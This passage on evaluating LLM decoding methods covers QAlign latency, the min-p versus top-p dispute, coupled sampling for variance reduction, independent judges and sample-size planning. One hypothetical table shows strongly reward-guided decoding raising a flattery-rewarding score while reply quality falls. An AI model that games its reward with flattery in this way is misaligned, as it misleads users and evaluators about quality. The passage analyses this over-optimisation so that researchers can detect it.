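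QAlign seems to use few tokens but take a long time. Each step restarts at a random position and rewrites about half the reply, so 1,024 steps generate roughly half as many tokens as 1,024 fresh replies. But each step depends on the result of the one before. At 20 milliseconds per token and 200 tokens per reply, 1,024 steps would take about 34 minutes. Majority voting and best-of-N can generate replies in parallel, so they could finish in seconds with enough processors.

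## What a fair comparison requires

In Faria and Smith's tests, QAlign beat best-of-1,024 by a large margin partly because best-of-N peaks at an N well below 1,024. An unsuitable setting, budget or judge can give either method a convincing win like this, even if every reported number is correct.

### Tuning both methods equally

Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and two of the baseline, then reports the highest score for each. On average, the new method's score will be 1.87 points too high and the baseline's 0.56 points too high, so the new method will seem 1.3 points better.

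Choosing settings on one set of prompts and measuring scores on another removes the bias that comes from picking settings that scored well by chance. The methods being compared still need a similar number of trials, because a longer search finds better settings. For a top-p baseline, the search should cover p and temperature together. Best-of-N needs its own search over p, temperature and N.

### The dispute over min-p

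Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p gives better and more varied text than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found no advantage when the methods were tuned equally.

The researchers tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a pretrained and a tuned version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Top-p, top-k and min-p each had six settings, while plain sampling had only the temperature to adjust. The experiments took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs. For each sampler, the researchers drew a number of settings at random, recorded the highest accuracy among them, and averaged this over 150 repeats. This average estimates the score someone would report after trying that many settings.

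When each sampler was tested with the same number of settings, min-p matched the others or did worse. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original tests judged by a language model tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The published table also gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). The revised paper gives 50.43% for top-p.

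The human ratings show how much a poor baseline setting can matter. People rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.

| Setting | Top-p quality | Min-p quality | Top-p diversity | Min-p diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity (top-p 0.1, min-p 0.2) | 5.96 | 7.06 | 2.40 | 5.83 |
| High diversity (top-p 0.9, min-p 0.05) | 7.67 | 8.02 | 7.04 | 7.74 |

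At p = 0.1, top-p is greedy whenever the leading token has a probability of at least 10%, which helps explain why the three stories were alike. Nguyen and colleagues pooled all the settings into one statistical test, which favoured min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity data, comparing min-p with top-p and with plain sampling. Five were significant at the 5% level. But 12 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time even if the samplers were identical. After a correction for this, only min-p's lead in quality over plain sampling at a temperature of 3 remained significant.

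Nguyen and colleagues have withdrawn their figures for how many software projects use min-p but kept their main claim. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick a temperature and keep it. They say they chose their settings from published recommendations, and that a second human study, with p at 0.9 and 0.95, reinforced their findings. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of that study, min-p led only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

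The two sides are partly answering different questions, as Nguyen and colleagues' accuracy figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K show.

| Sampler | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p is the better choice if the temperature has to be 1.5, but the most accurate answers come from lower temperatures, where the samplers perform about equally. A baseline should normally run at its best setting, so Schaeffer and colleagues have the better argument. However, their accuracy tests cover only GSM8K, and they accept that the original data are weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures. That benefit could matter for best-of-N if a task needs unusually varied candidates.

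### The same model, prompt and limits

Both methods should start from the same reference model and use the same reward model. Otherwise, one method may score higher because it used a better model. Smaller differences, such as the prompt format, can also change the ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues first ran every model with a prompt format meant for Llama, because the original researchers' public notebook did so. After they switched to the standard format, min-p scored higher than the other samplers for two of 12 models, both tuned versions of Gemma 2.

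A length limit can affect how a grading program scores a reply. Khanbayov and Kurban used a maths grader that accepts a reply only if all its marked final answers agree and are correct. A model that solves the problem, keeps writing and then gives a different answer gets no credit. If one method stops at 200 tokens and the other at 500, the second has more opportunity to lose credit this way.

Batch size, the number of replies processed together, can affect the probabilities too. Khanbayov and Kurban found that raw token scores changed by up to 0.94 between a batch size of 1 and batch sizes of 8 and 64. If the gap between two tokens' scores changed by that much, the odds between them would change by a factor of 2.6 at a temperature of 1. A researcher who runs a guided method one reply at a time and best-of-N in large batches might therefore be using slightly different reference models for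 the two methods.

### Equal computation or equal delay

The fair value of N depends on what the researcher holds equal. In the earlier example, token-level guidance considered ten candidates per token. With a reward model as large as the language model, it used 11 times as much computation as one plain reply, enough for best-of-5. With a reward model one twentieth the size, it used only 1.5 times as much, so the baseline at equal computation would be a single top-p reply.

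Matching the methods on delay gives a very different number of replies. In that example, the guided reply took 6 seconds, and best-of-16 took 4 seconds on hardware that could generate all 16 replies at once. The same guided method could therefore be compared with anything from one reply to 16 or more, and a paper that only describes the budgets as "comparable" leaves out the most important number. The compute used to train a prefix scorer should be reported separately, because a developer trains the scorer once and can use it for every later reply.

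### A judge that did not guide the replies

A guided method should score well on the reward that guides it, but a high score doesn't show that people would prefer its replies. Suppose a reward model scores a reply by adding its quality to the amount of flattery in it, while people care only about quality. A second reward model, trained on similar data, gives flattery half as much weight.

| Method | Quality | Flattery | Guiding reward | Second model's score |
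|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Guided, moderate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Guided, strong | −0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Best-of-4 gives the best replies, and strong guidance gives worse replies than using no reward model. Yet replies score higher on the guiding reward as guidance gets stronger, so a researcher who used the same reward for guidance and judging would miss this over-optimisation.

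The second model also ranks the four methods in the wrong order, although it was not used for guidance. A different judge helps only if it makes different errors, so a model trained on other data is a better choice than a larger version of the same reward model. Human judgements on at least a sample of the replies are the best protection against such errors.

The judge should also compare the two methods directly. Nguyen and colleagues compared each sampler with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that a model's preferences may not be transitive, meaning it can prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Indirect comparisons can mislead even when the judge is consistent. Suppose plain sampling always scores 3. Method X scores 4 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. Method Y scores 5 with probability 55% and 1 otherwise. X beats plain sampling more often than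 Y does, but Y beats X 73% of the time.

### Length, diversity and the reference for KL divergence

If a guided method wins with replies that are 40% longer, it may be winning simply because its reward model and the judge both score longer replies higher. Reporting average reply lengths lets readers see such a difference. A researcher can then repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length or use a win rate that corrects for length. Nguyen and colleagues reported a corrected win rate alongside the ordinary one.

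A win rate also can't show whether a method gives nearly the same reply every time. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, distinguish two errors a text generator can make. It can produce text that is unlikely under the target distribution, or fail to produce text that the distribution contains. Judges who read one reply at a time mostly notice the first error.

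Suppose half the good replies to a prompt are serious and half are humorous, and a method produces only serious ones. The KL divergence from the method to the target is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but in the other direction it is infinite. Pillutla and colleagues avoid infinite values by measuring both distributions against mixtures of the two. With an equal mixture, which is 75% serious, the divergences are 0.29 nats for the method and 0.14 for the target. Their MAUVE score summarises such pairs over all mixtures. They developed it to compare generated text with human writing, so a high score doesn't mean replies are helpful or safe.

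KL divergence is meaningful only if the researcher names the reference distribution. For best-of-N with top-p candidates, the usual formula leaves out the several nats that truncation can add. The divergence can be larger still for deterministic methods, such as the greedy version of ARGS. A method that always gives the same reply has a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that reply's reference probability. For a reply of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each, this is about 22 nats, even if the reply is ordinary.

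### How many samples a small difference needs

Even a well-matched comparison can be too small to detect a difference between the methods. Khanbayov and Kurban worked out how large a comparison between two truncation rules has to be, and found a way to reduce the required size.

Top-p, top-k, min-p and most similar rules all sort tokens by probability and keep some number from the top. At any step, the tokens kept by one rule therefore include all those kept by the other, which is why the study calls the rules nested. This makes it possible to run two samplers together, using a technique called coupling:

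1. Draw a token from the rule that keeps more tokens.
2. If the other rule also keeps that token, both samplers use it and go on to the next step.
3. If not, the narrower rule draws again from its own tokens. The two texts now differ, and the samplers continue independently.

Call the narrower rule's retained mass Z_A and the wider rule's Z_B. The samplers agree at a step with probability Z_A/Z_B. The narrower rule still draws each of its tokens with the right probability, because the shared draws and the repeated draws add up to it:

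$$\frac{P(i)}{Z_B} + \left(1 - \frac{Z_A}{Z_B}\right)\frac{P(i)}{Z_A} = \frac{P(i)}{Z_A}$$

In the six-token example, top-p at 0.9 keeps 0.91 of the probability mass and min-p at 0.1 keeps 0.96, so the samplers pick the same token 94.8% of the time. Over 100 steps like that one, their outputs would almost certainly diverge. At a peaked step where both keep the same tokens, they always pick the same one.

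The difference in accuracy between two samplers can't exceed the probability that their texts diverge, since identical texts get identical marks. This limit is usually too high to be useful. In eight comparisons, the measured difference in accuracy was never more than 2.4% of this limit. Guaranteeing a difference below 10 percentage points over 1,024 tokens would require the retained masses to agree to about one part in 10,000 at each step. Matching the rules' average retained masses doesn't achieve this. When Khanbayov and Kurban matched min-p and top-p at about 0.95, the samplers' texts still diverged on more than 99% of replies.

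The coupling is more useful for reducing noise. When the two texts never separate, the difference between their marks is exactly zero, and only the other prompts add random variation. Compared with running both samplers independently on the same prompts, coupling reduced the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8. The largest reduction was for min-p at 0.05 against top-p at 0.95 on GSM8K, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.9. (An estimate of 18.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was not statistically significant.)

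For that pair, detecting a difference of one percentage point with coupling would take about 6,300 prompts if each sampler answered each prompt once. Drawing k replies per prompt reduces the number needed to roughly

$$\frac{6{,}300}{k} + F$$

F reflects how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt, and extra replies to the same prompts can't average out that variation. The best estimate of F is zero, but it could be as high as 73.

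| Benchmark | Prompts available | Replies per prompt, best estimate | With F = 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8 | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 32 | 32 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 32 | More than 32 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | About 210 | No number is enough |

Khanbayov and Kurban tabulated the values of 8 and 32. If F is zero, the formula gives smaller minimums of about 5 for GSM8K and 13 for MATH-500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so if F is 73, no number of replies would be enough to detect a one-point difference.

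These numbers are rough guides. Khanbayov and Kurban measured the variation on GSM8K with one small model and five replies per prompt, then applied it to the other benchmarks and to much larger k. The method also assumes that both samplers start from the same token probabilities, so it doesn't cover guided decoding, which changes them. Comparing a guided method with top-p would require independent runs. Without coupling, even the min-p comparison would need about 24,000 prompts at one reply each, or 18 replies per prompt on GSM8K.

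### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to test blockwise selection with K continuations for each block of about 20 tokens. The reference model is tuned to follow instructions, the reward model is one twentieth its size, and all replies stop at 200 tokens. If the reward model caches text it has already processed, setting N = K gives best-of-N about the same computation budget as blockwise selection. The table gives each budget as a multiple of the computation for one plain reply.

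| Budget | Methods | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sampling | Temperature |
| 1 | Top-p | p, temperature |
| 4.2 | Best-of-N, guided | N or K up to 4 |
| 16.8 | Best-of-N, guided | N or K up to 16 |
| 67.2 | Best-of-N, guided | N or K up to 64 |

Each method gets 12 tuning trials at each budget. For best-of-N, the trials vary p, temperature and the number of candidates, N. For the guided method, they vary temperature, block length and the number of candidates per block, K. Both N and K can be set below the maximum the budget allows, because a method may do better with fewer candidates. Guidance selects among candidates at every block, so its best K will probably be smaller than the best N.

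The researcher collects 1,300 open-ended prompts and uses 300 for tuning, picking the best settings with a model trained on different data from the guiding reward model. On the other 1,000 prompts, people choose the better of two unlabeled replies shown in random order. They compare guided decoding with best-of-N, and each of these with top-p, at all three budgets. They also compare top-p with plain sampling, for ten comparisons in total.

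With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Correcting for ten comparisons widens it to 4.4, so a method needs a win rate above 54.4% to count as better. The researcher also reports the guiding reward, average length, variety across repeated replies, and KL divergence from the untruncated reference model at temperature 1.

| Result, judged by people | What it would show |
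|---|---|
| Top-p beats plain sampling, but neither reward-based method beats top-p | Truncation helps, but there is no evidence that the reward model does. |
| Best-of-N and guidance both beat top-p, with no clear difference between them | The reward model is useful. Applying it during generation has no demonstrated advantage. |
| Guidance beats best-of-N at the smallest budget only | Guidance saves computation, and a larger N makes up the difference. |
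| Guidance beats best-of-N at every budget | Guidance finds replies that people prefer to the best of 64 finished ones. A still larger N might catch up. |
| Best-of-N beats guidance, although guidance has the higher reward | Guidance has over-optimised the reward model. |
| Best-of-N beats guidance, and guidance has the lower reward | The reward model probably misjudges unfinished text. |

A result without a clear winner still limits how large the difference can be. If people preferred guidance 51% of the time, the corrected margin would rule out a true win rate above about 55%. Either method could still have a small advantage, and detecting an advantage of one or two percentage points would take many thousands of judgements.
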